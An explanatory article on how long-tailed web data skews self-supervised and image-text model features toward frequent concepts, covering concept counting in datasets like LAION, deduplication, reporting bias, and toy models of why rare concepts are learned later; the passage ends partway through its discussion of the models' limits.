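# How long-tailed web data biases learned features toward frequent concepts

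## Long tails, concepts and self-supervised learning

Most large image and language models learn from web data. A few subjects make up much of this data, while most appear rarely, and models tend to represent the common subjects better than the rare ones. Researchers call this a bias toward the head of a long-tailed distribution. It stems from how the data is collected and arises during pretraining, the large-scale training stage before developers adapt a model to particular tasks.

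### Web crawls

A web crawl is a large collection of pages that a program downloads automatically by following links from page to page. The best-known public crawls come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected pages since 2008 and shares them for free. Its November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl data.

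A web crawl covers only part of the web. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the dataset as a sample, and site owners can block the crawler. The crawler also prioritizes addresses close to the well-linked core of the web. The mix of subjects in a crawl therefore depends on both what people publish and which pages the crawler reaches.

Image datasets also come from the web, often with the text that accompanies each picture. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2 billion web images for *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* and note that product photos and text-heavy pictures, such as scanned documents, dominate the raw data.

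### Concepts, head and tail

A concept is the shared content of a group of similar data points, such as "dog" or "website". In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) prefer the word to "class" or "category" because people draw classes differently for different purposes and one image can belong to several. They do not define concepts further and instead infer them from the data. Measurement requires a list of concepts, though, so studies usually use class names or nouns from a test set. Concept frequency is the number of pretraining samples in which a concept appears.

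*Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2019) reports that among 99 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, 256,758 carry the hashtag "baseball" and 226 carry "guenon", the name of a group of African monkeys. In ImageNet, a hand-labelled set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, baseball and guenon each have about 1,300 images. Plenty of baseball pictures on Flickr surely have no tag, but tagging habits alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a thousand to one.

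In a long-tailed distribution like Flickr's, a few concepts (the head) account for most of the samples, while many others (the tail) have few each. The usual model is a power law, in which the k-th most frequent concept has a share of the samples proportional to 1/k^α. When α = 0, all concepts are equally common, and a larger α gives the head a larger share.

In a dataset of 1,000,000 images and 1,000 concepts, with one concept per image and α = 1, each concept's share of the images is proportional to 1/rank. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 is about 7.485, so the top concept has 1/7.485 of the images, or about 134,000. The concept of rank 2 has half as many, the concept of rank 10 has a tenth as many, and the last concept has about 134. The top 10 concepts have 39% of all images and the top 100 have 69%. An even split would give every concept 1,000 images, but only 133 concepts have at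 least that many.

Changing α while keeping everything else fixed gives quite different datasets:

| α | Images of the top concept | Images of the last concept | Share of the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.5 | about 16,000 | about 510 | 8% |
| 1 | about 134,000 | about 134 | 39% |
| 2 | about 608,000 | fewer than 1 | 94% |

The example is a simplification because real images contain many concepts at once. *Mind the Tail* (2026) illustrates this with bird photographs, in which "bird" and "branch" recur across many images while odd details of plumage or background appear in a few. A single photograph can therefore contain both head and tail concepts, so images cannot be sorted cleanly into frequent and rare ones.

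### Targets from unlabelled data

A model turns each input into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and inputs with similar content should get similar vectors. In an example from CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, the embedding for "raccoon" lies closer to the one for "rabbit" than to the one for "table". A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The components and directions of the embedding are the model's features.

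Older image models learned their features from hand-made labels. Self-supervised learning instead trains on unlabelled data, with targets made from the data itself. Yang and colleagues sort self-supervised methods for images by where the target lies. Some methods compare embeddings with one another, and others predict the raw pixels.

Contrastive learning compares embeddings. It pulls those of matching pairs together and pushes those of other pairs apart. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, both members of a pair come from one image. The program draws a batch of N images, makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, and embeds all 2N copies. For each copy, the model has to identify its partner among the other 2N − 1. The loss, the error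 that training pushes down, is

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ],

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity to the partner, the sum runs over all the other copies including the partner, and τ is a constant, the temperature, that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The alterations do real work here. Two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, and Chen and colleagues suspect that without colour distortion a network matches crops by colour and learns little else. Every other image in the batch counts as a non-match, including other pictures of the same concept. In the 1,000-concept example, a batch of 4,096 images would hold about 547 of the top concept, and more than half of all batches would contain no image of the last one.

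The masked reconstruction method in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cuts each image into square patches and hides a random 75% of them. The encoder, the part of the network that produces the embeddings, receives only the visible quarter. A smaller network, the decoder, then predicts the pixel values of the hidden patches, and the loss is the mean squared difference between predicted and true pixels on those patches only. The decoder is discarded after pretraining. The masking share has to be high because a model can fill in one missing patch by extending its neighbours, without recognising the object. The loss never compares images with each other, so the target for a picture of a guenon is the same whether the rest of the batch shows monkeys or baseball.

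CLIP takes its targets from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, with one encoder for images and another for text. In each batch of N = 32,768 pairs, the program computes the similarity of every image to every caption. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N others, scoring the match both from image to caption and from caption to image. The name CLIP now also covers the family of models built this way. Whether this is self-supervised is partly a matter of taste. Radford and colleagues point out that researchers have described such methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised, while Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, reserve "self-supervised" for training on images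 alone. For long tails, the practical difference from image-only training is that a concept can be rare in the images, in the captions or in both.

Next-word prediction serves the same purpose for language models. At each position in a text, the model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows, averaged over all positions. The text needs no annotation because, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in *Speech and Language Processing*, "the natural sequence of words is its own supervision". If few pages mention a fact, few of these predictions involve it.

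### How researchers test features

People don't want the model for any of these training tasks, so researchers need a separate test of what its features encode. The standard test is the linear probe. Researchers freeze the network, compute embeddings for a labelled dataset, and train a linear classifier on those embeddings. If a weighted sum of the features can tell guenons from other monkeys, the features encode the difference. SimCLR's features reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet in this test, matching ResNet-50, a standard image network, when it is trained on the labels.

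A low probe score does not prove that the information is missing. One masked autoencoder trained by He and colleagues scored 73.5% with a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning, which continues training the whole network on labelled data. Part of what the network had learned was in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

Zero-shot classification needs no labelled examples of the test task. The tester writes each class name into a phrase such as "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the phrases with CLIP's text encoder, embeds the image, and picks the class whose phrase embedding is closest to the image's. The best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way. On most datasets, zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 points below that of a linear classifier trained on the same model's features. A zero-shot failure on a rare concept may therefore mean that the image features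 don't separate the concept from its neighbours, or that they separate it well but the text encoder represents its name poorly. Some common names are also misleading, such as "boxer", which means a dog in one of the test sets but an athlete in much of the web.

Both kinds of test usually involve a distribution shift, a difference between training and test data. Test data from outside the training distribution is called out-of-distribution. Sketches and satellite photos are a shift for a model trained on ordinary snapshots, and an evenly balanced test set is a shift for a model pretrained on long-tailed data. In the 1,000-concept example, the 133 concepts with at least 1,000 images make up 73% of the pretraining data. They make up only 13% of a test with equal numbers per concept, so average accuracy on that test mostly reflects concepts the model rarely saw.

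### The claim about skewed data

Web collections are long-tailed, and Vo and colleagues write that this skew produces "features biased towards head concepts while ignoring those further in the tail". *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) makes much the same diagnosis and adds that builders of large models commonly respond by cutting back head concepts and boosting tail ones. Vo and colleagues argue that pretraining data should be large, diverse and balanced, meaning that each concept has roughly the same number of data points. They balance the data using hierarchical k-means, which groups similar items in repeated rounds so that one can sample evenly across the groups.

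This conflates claims about the data, the cause and a cure, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The measured skew of a dataset depends on the unit counted. Hashtags, caption nouns and clusters of embeddings may give different values of α for the same dataset.

Several groups had found that features got worse when they trained on random internet images, and Vo and colleagues write that the long tail is the likely reason. But raw web images differ from ImageNet in many ways besides class balance, so it takes a controlled experiment to show that the skew causes the bias. Vo and colleagues resampled ImageNet so that its class sizes followed power laws with exponent α, pretrained on each version without labels, and measured linear classification on ImageNet. Accuracy was 82.7% for the original, 79.0% at α = 0.5, 74.2% at α = 1 and 57.0% at α = 2.

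The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is less certain. ImageNet has only about 1,300 images per class, so a skewed version must either repeat images from frequent classes or be smaller than the original. Either way, the model sees fewer distinct images, which may explain some of the drop in performance. An average over classes also doesn't show whether only the rare classes got worse.

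Caron and colleagues' results point the other way. They pretrained on 96 million raw Flickr images, with rare and common concepts in their natural proportions, and their features scored 79.7 on Pascal VOC object classification. The best earlier unsupervised method in their comparison, pretrained on ImageNet, scored 78.5. Because the two methods differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skew, but the quantity of data may have made up for much of the imbalance.

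Whether rebalancing removes the bias is a separate question. Curation means choosing which collected data to train on, and rebalancing is curation or sampling that lowers the share of frequent concepts and raises that of rare ones. The simplest version is a cap. Radford and colleagues capped CLIP's data at 20,000 image-text pairs for each of 500,000 search queries. In the 1,000-concept example, a cap of 1,000 images per concept would reduce the ratio of the most to the least frequent concept from 1,000 to about 7.5. It would also discard 60% of the data, leaving about 402,000 images, and the rarest concept would still have only 134.

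A model pretrained on the capped set could do better on the tail because rare concepts fill more of each batch, or worse because it has less data to learn from. Curation can also help for reasons that have little to do with balance, such as removing near-identical product photos. Siméoni and colleagues built a large part of DINOv3's training data with the curation method of Vo and colleagues, but they also included ImageNet itself, so the model's ImageNet scores don't show how much balance contributed.

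## Which concepts fill a web crawl, and how they are counted

Web data is skewed because people photograph, sell and write about some things far more than others, because caption writers leave out much of what their pictures show, and because sites copy one another's pages. Researchers have measured these causes, mostly separately and on different datasets.

### What people publish

Yang and colleagues noted that product photos and text-heavy pictures dominate raw web images, and this pattern partly survives cleaning. *MONET* (2026), which describes an open dataset for training image generators, cites for comparison the mix of training images that Alibaba reported for its generator Qwen-Image: 27.4% design, 21.7% objects, 13.6% urban scenes, 12.9% people, 12.5% nature and 7.0% food. These shares describe a curated set whose makers chose the categories, but design still has more than twice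 the share of nature, which covers animals, plants and landscapes.

Image-text datasets also cover places unevenly. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) chose 20 everyday things, including houses, beaches, cars and flags, and sampled up to a million English captions mentioning each from widely used datasets. It then used a language model to identify the country each caption refers to. Among captions that name a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48%, all of Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. In Re-LAION, a cleaned version of the LAION dataset, which was built from Common Crawl, 15 countries account for 77.2%.

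A country's share of captions follows the size of its economy. In Re-LAION, that share has a correlation of 0.84 with nominal GDP, but only 0.34 with the number of internet users and 0.26 with population. This pattern fits a web full of shops, hotels and travel agencies better than one where captions simply reflect who is online, though a correlation across countries can't establish that.

South America's share also depends on the caption language. It is 26.4% in the Spanish captions of the same collection, so a developer who keeps only English captions moves most of South America into the tail.

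Some unevenness is reasonable, since a country with no coast should have no beach captions. Basu and colleagues therefore compared Re-LAION with real-world statistics for eight of the 20 things. They called a country underrepresented if its share of the captions was less than two thirds of its real share, and overrepresented if it was at least 1.5 times that share. On average, 33.8% of countries were underrepresented and 32.4% were overrepresented. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented.

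These findings come only from the minority of captions that mention a place. Between 55% and 58% of the English captions give no location, and the share varies by subject. In Re-LAION, 83% of kitchen captions lack a location, compared with 17% of hotel captions, because hotels have more reason to name their town than sellers of kitchen cabinets do.

### What caption writers leave out

People rarely write down everything they see, and linguists call the resulting gap reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) measured it in image captions. Someone who posts a picture from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people behind the field.

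Their explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that speakers try to say as much as the listener needs and no more. "A cat and a dog" is enough for most purposes. "A cat left of a dog" gives the cat unneeded prominence and doesn't make clear whose left is meant. Writing "six cats" requires counting them, and tells most readers little more than "a group of cats" would. Captions also rarely mention what a picture doesn't contain.

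To see how rare such wording is, Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, an English collection of about 2 billion image-text pairs, for keywords such as "right of". A keyword hit can be spurious, as in "right of way", so they checked 100 hits of each type by hand and scaled the totals down accordingly.

| Type of wording | Captions with a keyword | Estimated captions that really use it |
|---|---|---|
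| Position | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Number | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| Negation | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Before and after | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions. The table also shows that only about one in five keyword hits for numbers was genuine, so keyword counts in general can be unreliable.

Captions can leave out information about number and position that the photographs contain, depending on the instructions given to the people writing them. Kamath and colleagues compared captions that annotators had written for the same photographs under different instructions. Two sets of instructions produced two to three times as many statements about number and position as a third set did. Web users get no instructions when they caption their own pictures.

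Writers tend to leave out what readers already assume, which distorts counts of ordinary things. "Green banana" appears more often than "yellow banana" because readers assume bananas are yellow. In plain text, "people murder" is a likelier phrase than "people breathe". A count of mentions can therefore rank unusual things above common ones.

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) counts mentions in the captions of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million image-caption pairs, and finds that words for objects, colours and food generally occur more often than words for mental states or moral judgments. Part of that difference surely comes from what a camera can show. The paper cautions that such counts cannot separate how common a thing is from how many words exist for it and how people write captions.

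### Copied pages

Duplicate text adds to the skew. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, traces duplicates in Common Crawl text to repeated crawls of the same site, near-copies of a document on several pages, and boilerplate such as menus and footers. The deduplication process first removes exact copies. It then groups documents that differ only slightly, for example in the header, and keeps the most recent from each group. Finally, it deletes repeated passages inside the remaining documents.

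Web crawls can contain many copies of the same text. *RefinedGAW* (2026) covers repeated crawls of German academic websites. Text extraction and a minimum length of 300 characters reduced 1.88 billion page captures to 786 million documents, and removing exact copies left 111 million, so the average text appeared about seven times. Most of the copies probably come from crawling the same sites repeatedly, but even within one crawl, 31% of the texts came from more than one capture.

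Copying seems to inflate the counts of templates more than the counts of subjects. In ClimbMix, a text corpus for language models, the largest groups of identical documents are mostly failed extractions and site boilerplate, according to *CMASS* (2026). The largest group consists of copies of an empty widget from the software behind many university research portals. Length matters most in whether a document has an exact copy, and 19.68% of documents shorter than 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) have one. Exact matching also misses many copies that are nearly identical. For example, two of the twenty largest groups show the same text and differ by a single whitespace byte.

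Web image collections also contain many duplicates. Vo and colleagues first used a simple fingerprint to remove duplicates from their web images, which left 1.2 billion. A second pass with a stricter copy detector left 743 million, but it also removed images too close to the test sets, so not every image it removed was a copy of another in the pool.

Whether copies should count toward concept frequency depends on the purpose. If fifty shops use the same photograph of a kettle, a model trained on the raw data receives fifty copies but only one view of a kettle.

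### Counting from a list

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu et al., 2024) is the most detailed attempt to count concepts from a list. It covers 4,029 concepts in five image-text datasets of 3 million to 400 million pairs.

The list of concepts comes from 27 test sets. For classification sets, the concepts are the class names, which include objects ("goldfish"), scenes ("abbey") and actions ("brushing teeth"). For the other sets, they are the nouns in the captions and prompts. Concepts with fewer than five test examples were excluded.

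To count concepts in captions, a program picks out the nouns and reduces every word to its dictionary form, or lemma, so "dogs" becomes "dog". It then builds an index that lists the captions containing each lemma. The frequency of "goldfish" is the number of captions listed for it. For a name of several words, the program counts the captions listed under every word. It ignores word order, so a caption about a snake seen at night would count toward "night snake", a species.

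Images have no words to index, so Udandarao and colleagues used RAM++, a pretrained model that estimates the probability that each concept in a list is present in an image. They gave it a short GPT-4-written description of each concept to help with synonyms and subtypes. They counted an image as containing a concept if the probability exceeded a threshold. They tried 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and chose 0.7, because lower values let in many images that didn't show the concept. Raising the threshold also lowers recall, the share of images showing the concept that are counted.

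The final count includes only pairs that appear in both searches. A photograph of a guenon captioned "our day at the zoo" does not count toward "guenon", and neither does a caption about guenons beside a picture of a gift shop. This removes many false hits, such as pictures of Tiger Woods under "tiger". It also removes every pair whose caption writer saw no need to name the animal, so reporting bias affects the count.

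Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, counted concepts from captions alone. Because a concept can have many names, they first asked ChatGPT for common ways of referring to it, such as "Panthera tigris" for "tiger", and collected every caption containing any of these terms. Some terms have several meanings, so the search for "tiger" also returns "tiger shark swimming in water" and captions about Tiger Woods. To exclude these, they gave Llama-2, an open language model, each caption and a definition of the concept (a large, striped Asian cat), and counted only the captions it judged to refer to that concept.

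Counting concepts by their names in captions requires about 60 gigabytes of text for LAION-400M, instead of some 10 terabytes with the images. The choice of name affects the count. "ATM" is ten times as frequent in LAION as "cash machine", ImageNet's name for the same thing.

Parashar and colleagues checked the filter on 32 image-text pairs per concept and adjusted the definitions until precision, the share of accepted captions that are correct, passed 85%. The definitions matter because "samoyed" can mean a dog breed or a member of a Siberian people. At 85% precision, a count of 1,000 contains about 850 genuine mentions, a small error when counts differ by a factor of a thousand. But precision does not account for captions that the synonym list missed, or for the many tiger images whose captions do not mention tigers.

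Basu and colleagues measured how well a plain word search finds place names without such help. On 5,000 real captions that they had labelled by hand, matching against a database of places was right 90% of the time when it gave a country (precision), but found only 28% of the countries (recall). When they inserted place names from all over the world into captions, recall rose to 80% and precision fell to 24%. A language model that could look up candidates in the same database scored above 90% on both measures in both tests. The same problem probably affects searches for animals and objects, where errors can also be large and their direction depends on the text.

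### What the counts show

In all five datasets, over two thirds of the 4,029 concepts have an almost negligible frequency relative to the dataset's size. Parashar and colleagues also found long tails when they counted the 1,000 ImageNet classes in LAION-400M and LAION-2B. The tail persists even where builders cap the number of image-text pairs per search query. These frequencies matter because image-text models are less accurate on rare concepts.

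The datasets also have similar concept frequencies. Udandarao and colleagues compared four of them and found correlations from 0.63 (CC-3M and LAION-400M) to 0.97 (CC-12M and YFCC-15M, a set of Flickr photographs with their users' text).

| Dataset | Correlation with LAION-400M | Pairs with no shared concept | Mismatched pairs in a hand check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 0.63 | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| CC-12M | 0.74 | 17.3% | 14.5% |
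| YFCC-15M | 0.76 | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | – | 14.3% | – |
| LAION-400M | 1 | 5.3% | 7.0% |

Udandarao and colleagues take the correlations as a sign that the internet itself is long-tailed, and that any dataset drawn from it will be too. That seems broadly right, but the correlations may overstate how closely the datasets agree. They used the same concept list, word index and tagger throughout, so these tools will tend to miss the same concepts in every dataset, and shared errors raise a correlation. If they used raw counts instead of logarithms, a few very frequent concepts would also dominate the result, which would then depend little on the order of the rare ones.

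The country counts are a partly independent check. Basu and colleagues used different tools and found that Re-LAION, DataComp-1B and CC12M share 12 of their top 15 countries, although CC12M comes from Google's own crawlers and the other two from Common Crawl. This supports the idea that the datasets share their most frequent concepts, but it doesn't show that their rare concepts match.

The last two columns of the table cover misalignment between image and caption. Udandarao and colleagues call a pair misaligned if the concepts found in the image and in the caption don't overlap. The rate ranges from about 5% to 36%. This rule also counts a pair as misaligned when the caption correctly names something outside the list, so they checked 200 random pairs from each of four datasets by eye. The two sets of figures agree within the sampling margin of roughly 3 to 7 percentage points.

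YFCC-15M stands out because nobody had filtered its text for quality. In its millions of captions, Flickr users often describe the occasion without saying what the picture shows.

### Counting with clusters

Clustering can show what a collection contains without a list of concepts drawn up first. Vo and colleagues computed an embedding for each of their 743 million images and ran k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a fixed number of groups to minimize the total squared distance between the points and their group's centre. Of the 10,000 groups, 300 contained images of websites.

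K-means splits large concepts into many groups and merges small ones, rather than giving each concept its own group. Vo and colleagues give an example with three groups on a line, where 5,000 points lie close to 1, two lie at 2 and two lie at 3. The natural grouping has centres at 1, 2 and 3. K-means instead splits the points near 1 into two groups and merges the other four into one, because this cuts the total squared distance from points to their centres to roughly a third.

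This flaw is useful for counting. In theory, the density of the centres is proportional to p^(d/(d+2)), where p is the density of the data and d is the number of dimensions. For d = 1,000 the exponent is 0.998, so the number of groups a concept receives is nearly proportional to its share of the images. By that reasoning, websites make up about 3% of the pool, or about 22 million images. The true share may be higher, because real images don't fill all the dimensions of the embedding. A smaller effective d gives large concepts disproportionately few groups.

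Bedrooms, indoor scenes and buildings account for another 9 of the 50 largest clusters, which together hold more than 35 million images, or about 5% of the pool. The pictures could come from property listings, hotels and furniture shops, though the clusters don't show where they came from.

Clusters have no names, and naming them again requires a list of concepts. Vo and colleagues matched each cluster to an ImageNet class by comparing its centre with ImageNet images. ImageNet has a class for websites but none for many other kinds of graphic, so the 300 clusters may include banners and infographics. The embeddings also came from a network that Vo and colleagues had pretrained on ImageNet, which may separate dog breeds better than types of document. They had already discarded every image whose shorter side was below 112 or above 512 pixels, which probably removed more icons and high-resolution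 photographs than pictures of ordinary web size.

### Errors in the tail

The counts are least reliable for rare concepts, which is where they matter most.

The list itself creates some of the tail. Several of the test sets consist entirely of bird species, aircraft variants or car models, so the list includes concepts as narrow as "1993 Volvo 240 Sedan" alongside ones as broad as "dog". Broad words such as "dog" are bound to appear more often than the names of individual breeds, and ambiguous words such as "watch", "bear" and "fly" are counted under several meanings. A list of household objects would probably give a flatter curve. The list also leaves out any concept that no test set names.

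The tagger, RAM++, is itself a pretrained model and may well recognise rare things less reliably than common ones. In that case a strict threshold would make the tail look thinner than it is. If LAION-400M truly contained no examples of the concepts with a count of zero, models trained on it should do badly on them. But three such models scored 47%, 52% and 60%, about the same as on concepts with one to ten examples. Models trained on the much smaller CC-3M scored only 4% to 5% on concepts with a count of zero in that dataset. The search probably missed many examples in the larger dataset, which is a simpler explanation than models recognising, say, an unseen bird from the words in its name. Udandarao and colleagues left zero counts out of their main analysis because of this noise.

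The published list of 290 rare concepts has a median count of 97.5, and three entries have a count of zero: the red-necked grebe, the SR-20 aircraft and the globe-flower. The grebe is a water bird that lives across much of the northern hemisphere, so its absence from 400 million pairs is hard to believe. All three names contain a hyphen, so the word index may have failed to match them.

A newer count addresses some of this. In *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2025) called the list of 4,029 "rather limited" and extended it to 19,261 with class names from three larger vocabularies. They applied it to 128 million pairs from DataComp, an image-text collection also drawn from Common Crawl. They report that RAM++ gives poorly calibrated probabilities on such a varied list, so they passed its tags with at least 0.75 confidence to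 GroundingDINO, a model that draws a box around each object it finds. They ran GroundingDINO at four image sizes and merged the boxes.

Only 12,253 concepts had a confirmed example in the 128 million pairs, leaving about 7,000, or 36% of the list, with none. Some of these are surely absent or very rare. One of the two models must have missed others, and the count doesn't show which are which. The second check makes the matches more reliable but can't recover examples the first model missed.

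Many web datasets are lists of image addresses, so they can also lose images over time. When Ghosh and colleagues tried to download a standard DataComp subset in September 2024, only 79% of the images were still available. Two teams that count the same dataset a year apart may therefore be counting different images.

Even a correct count is a poor measure of variety. Basu and colleagues measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different images a set contains. In Re-LAION, Norway appears more often than Mexico but has a lower score, because its pictures are mostly mountains, views and bridges. Across countries, the rank correlation between frequency and diversity averaged 0.54. Removing exact, near and semantically similar copies from LAION-400M leaves about 200 million pairs, so a raw count can overstate how much distinct training data a popular subject has.

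Counts of subjects in text are coarser. *Organize the Web* (2025) labels a corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic, such as "Science & Technology", and by format. These labels show the broad make-up of a crawl and how quality filters change it. But each page gets only one topic, and the topics are too wide to show whether a crawl has ten pages about guenons or ten thousand. The paper suggests finer topics and several labels per page as next steps.

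## Why rare concepts are learned later and given less room

Training lowers a loss averaged over all samples. Gradient descent, the basic method, repeatedly moves the model's weights a small step in the direction that lowers this average fastest. The gradient, which sets that direction, is also an average over samples, so a concept that makes up a share p of the samples contributes roughly a share p of the gradient. In the 1,000-concept example with α = 1, the most frequent concept contributes about 13% and the least frequent about 0.013%.

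A model can still learn good features for a concept that makes up a small share of the training data, because small updates add up over a long training run. It could learn a rare concept late but eventually represent it as well as a frequent one. It could also permanently give the rare concept a smaller part of the embedding.

### A model small enough to solve by hand

Suppose that each image shows exactly one concept, and that every image of concept i is the same input vector, with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The inputs of any two concepts are then at right angles. The encoder is a matrix W, and the embedding of concept i is the i-th column of W. Let Σ be the matrix with the shares p₁, p₂, … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training minimises

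−tr(WΣWᵀ) + ½‖WᵀW‖².

The first term is minus the average squared length of the embeddings. Both views of an image are the same vector here, so the average squared length equals the average similarity of matching pairs, which contrastive learning raises. The second term sums the squared inner products between all pairs of columns, which keeps the embeddings from growing without limit or all pointing the same way. The first term weights each concept by its share, while the second counts all concepts equally.

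In *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning*, Ji, Deng and colleagues (2021) used the same penalty in a linear model that also reduces the similarity of non-matching pairs. They connected the model's best encoder to principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

Call the squared length of concept i's embedding its strength, s_i. With very small steps, gradient descent follows dW/dt = 2W(Σ − WᵀW). If the embeddings start at right angles to one another, they stay that way, and each strength has its own equation:

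ds_i/dt = 4s_i(p_i − s_i).

A strength grows in proportion to its current size, so it barely moves at first, then rises steeply and levels off at p_i. From a small starting value s₀, it reaches half its final value after a time of

ln((p_i − s₀)/s₀) / (4p_i).

The share in the denominator matters most. With s₀ = 10⁻⁶, the concept of rank 100 takes about 61 times as long as the top concept, and the last concept takes about 414 times as long. These ratios are below 100 and 1,000 because rare concepts have lower final values and so less far to grow. When the concept of rank 100 is halfway to its final strength, the last concept has reached only 1.5% of its own.

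Taking larger steps doesn't remove the delay. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, explain why with an even simpler example, in which each class k has its own parameter and its own squared error, weighted by its share p_k. The target for every parameter is zero, and after t steps of size a, the parameter of class k is (1 − a·p_k)ᵗ times its starting value. Steps much larger than 1/p₁ make the most frequent class overshoot, so that class limits the step size for all the others. If a = 1/p₁ in the 1,000-concept example, the top concept finishes in one step, but the concept of rank 100 needs 69 steps to halve its error and the concept of rank 1,000 needs 693.

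Training for longer doesn't make the strengths equal either. Each strength settles at p_i, so the top concept's embedding ends up about 32 times as long as the last one's. In this noise-free model, a linear probe could still recognise the last concept by giving its direction a large weight. In a real network, differences in pose, lighting and background would easily obscure such a small signal.

The number of dimensions also limits which concepts are learned. An embedding with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles, and the lowest-loss solution uses them for the 100 most frequent concepts. The other 900, which cover 31% of the images, get a strength of zero. Linear reconstruction has a similar problem. Ji and colleagues point out that a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input and then rebuilds it, also arrives at the PCA solution.

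All 1,000 concepts could fit in 100 dimensions. A thousand random directions in that space typically have cosine similarities of about 0.1 with one another, and hardly any pair exceeds 0.5, so a classifier that picks the closest direction could tell the concepts apart. The encoder drops 900 of them because doing so lowers the loss.

### The same data under another loss

A different contrastive loss has a quite different optimum. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, proposed

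−2·E[f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)ᵀf(x⁻))²],

where f is the encoder, x and x⁺ are altered copies of one image, x⁻ is a copy of an independently drawn image, and E is an average. The repulsion now depends on frequency as well. Rare concepts attract their own copies less often, but they also meet other images of their own concept less often.

HaoChen and colleagues analyse this loss with a graph whose points are all possible altered images. The weight of the link between two points is the probability that both come from the same original. They divide each weight by the square root of the product of the two points' total weights. The best embedding consists of the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix, up to a rescaling that doesn't affect a linear probe. If no altered image could come from two different concepts, each concept forms a separate piece of the graph. Each piece then contributes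 an eigenvalue of exactly 1, however rare its concept, because the division cancels the concept's share of the data.

In the 1,000-concept example, the embedding of concept i therefore ends with a squared length of 1/p_i, provided it has at least 1,000 dimensions. The rarest concept now has the longest embedding. Each concept's share p_i times its squared length is 1, so rare and frequent concepts carry equal weight.

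Gradient descent still gets to the rare ones late. Write n_i for the squared length of concept i's embedding. If the embeddings start at right angles, then

dn_i/dt = 8p_i·n_i(1 − p_i·n_i),

so the early growth rate is again proportional to the share. The table gives each concept's figures relative to those of the top concept, with all squared lengths starting at 10⁻⁶.

| Rank | Linear model: time to half the final value | Linear model: final squared length | Spectral loss: time to half the final value | Spectral loss: final squared length |
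|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.1 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 61 | 0.01 | 129 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 414 | 0.001 | about 1,440 | 1,000 |

The delays are longer under the spectral loss because rare concepts have further to grow. When the concept of rank 100 is halfway to its final value, the rarest has grown less than eightfold from 10⁻⁶, and its final value is about 7,500. Even if the optimum is equal across concepts, rare ones will be poorly learned if training stops long before the model reaches it.

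With only 100 dimensions, the spectral loss has many equally good solutions. An embedding can reach the minimum by keeping any 100 of the 1,000 concepts and dropping the rest, or by keeping all 1,000 at a tenth of their full weight in overlapping directions. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition.

Gradient descent favors the solutions that give most of the space to frequent concepts. The gradient becomes zero as soon as the embeddings fill all 100 dimensions, and the frequent concepts grow fastest, so roughly the 100 most frequent fill most of the space before the others have grown much. Rare concepts then keep whatever small values they have. In this model, they get less room because they are learned later.

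HaoChen and colleagues also prove that a linear probe on these features makes few errors if the classes are well separated and the embedding has enough dimensions. Their guarantee applies to the average error over the natural distribution. If a class makes up 0.01% of the data, the probe can misclassify every example in it and add only 0.01 percentage points to the error.

### How far the small models reach

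Both calculations simplify heavily. They assume one concept per image, no noise and no nonlinear layers, and they treat training as a continuous process. Real concepts also overlap. Images of guenons share fur, eyes and leaves with images of more common subjects, so the model can learn some of the features it needs for guenons from those images.

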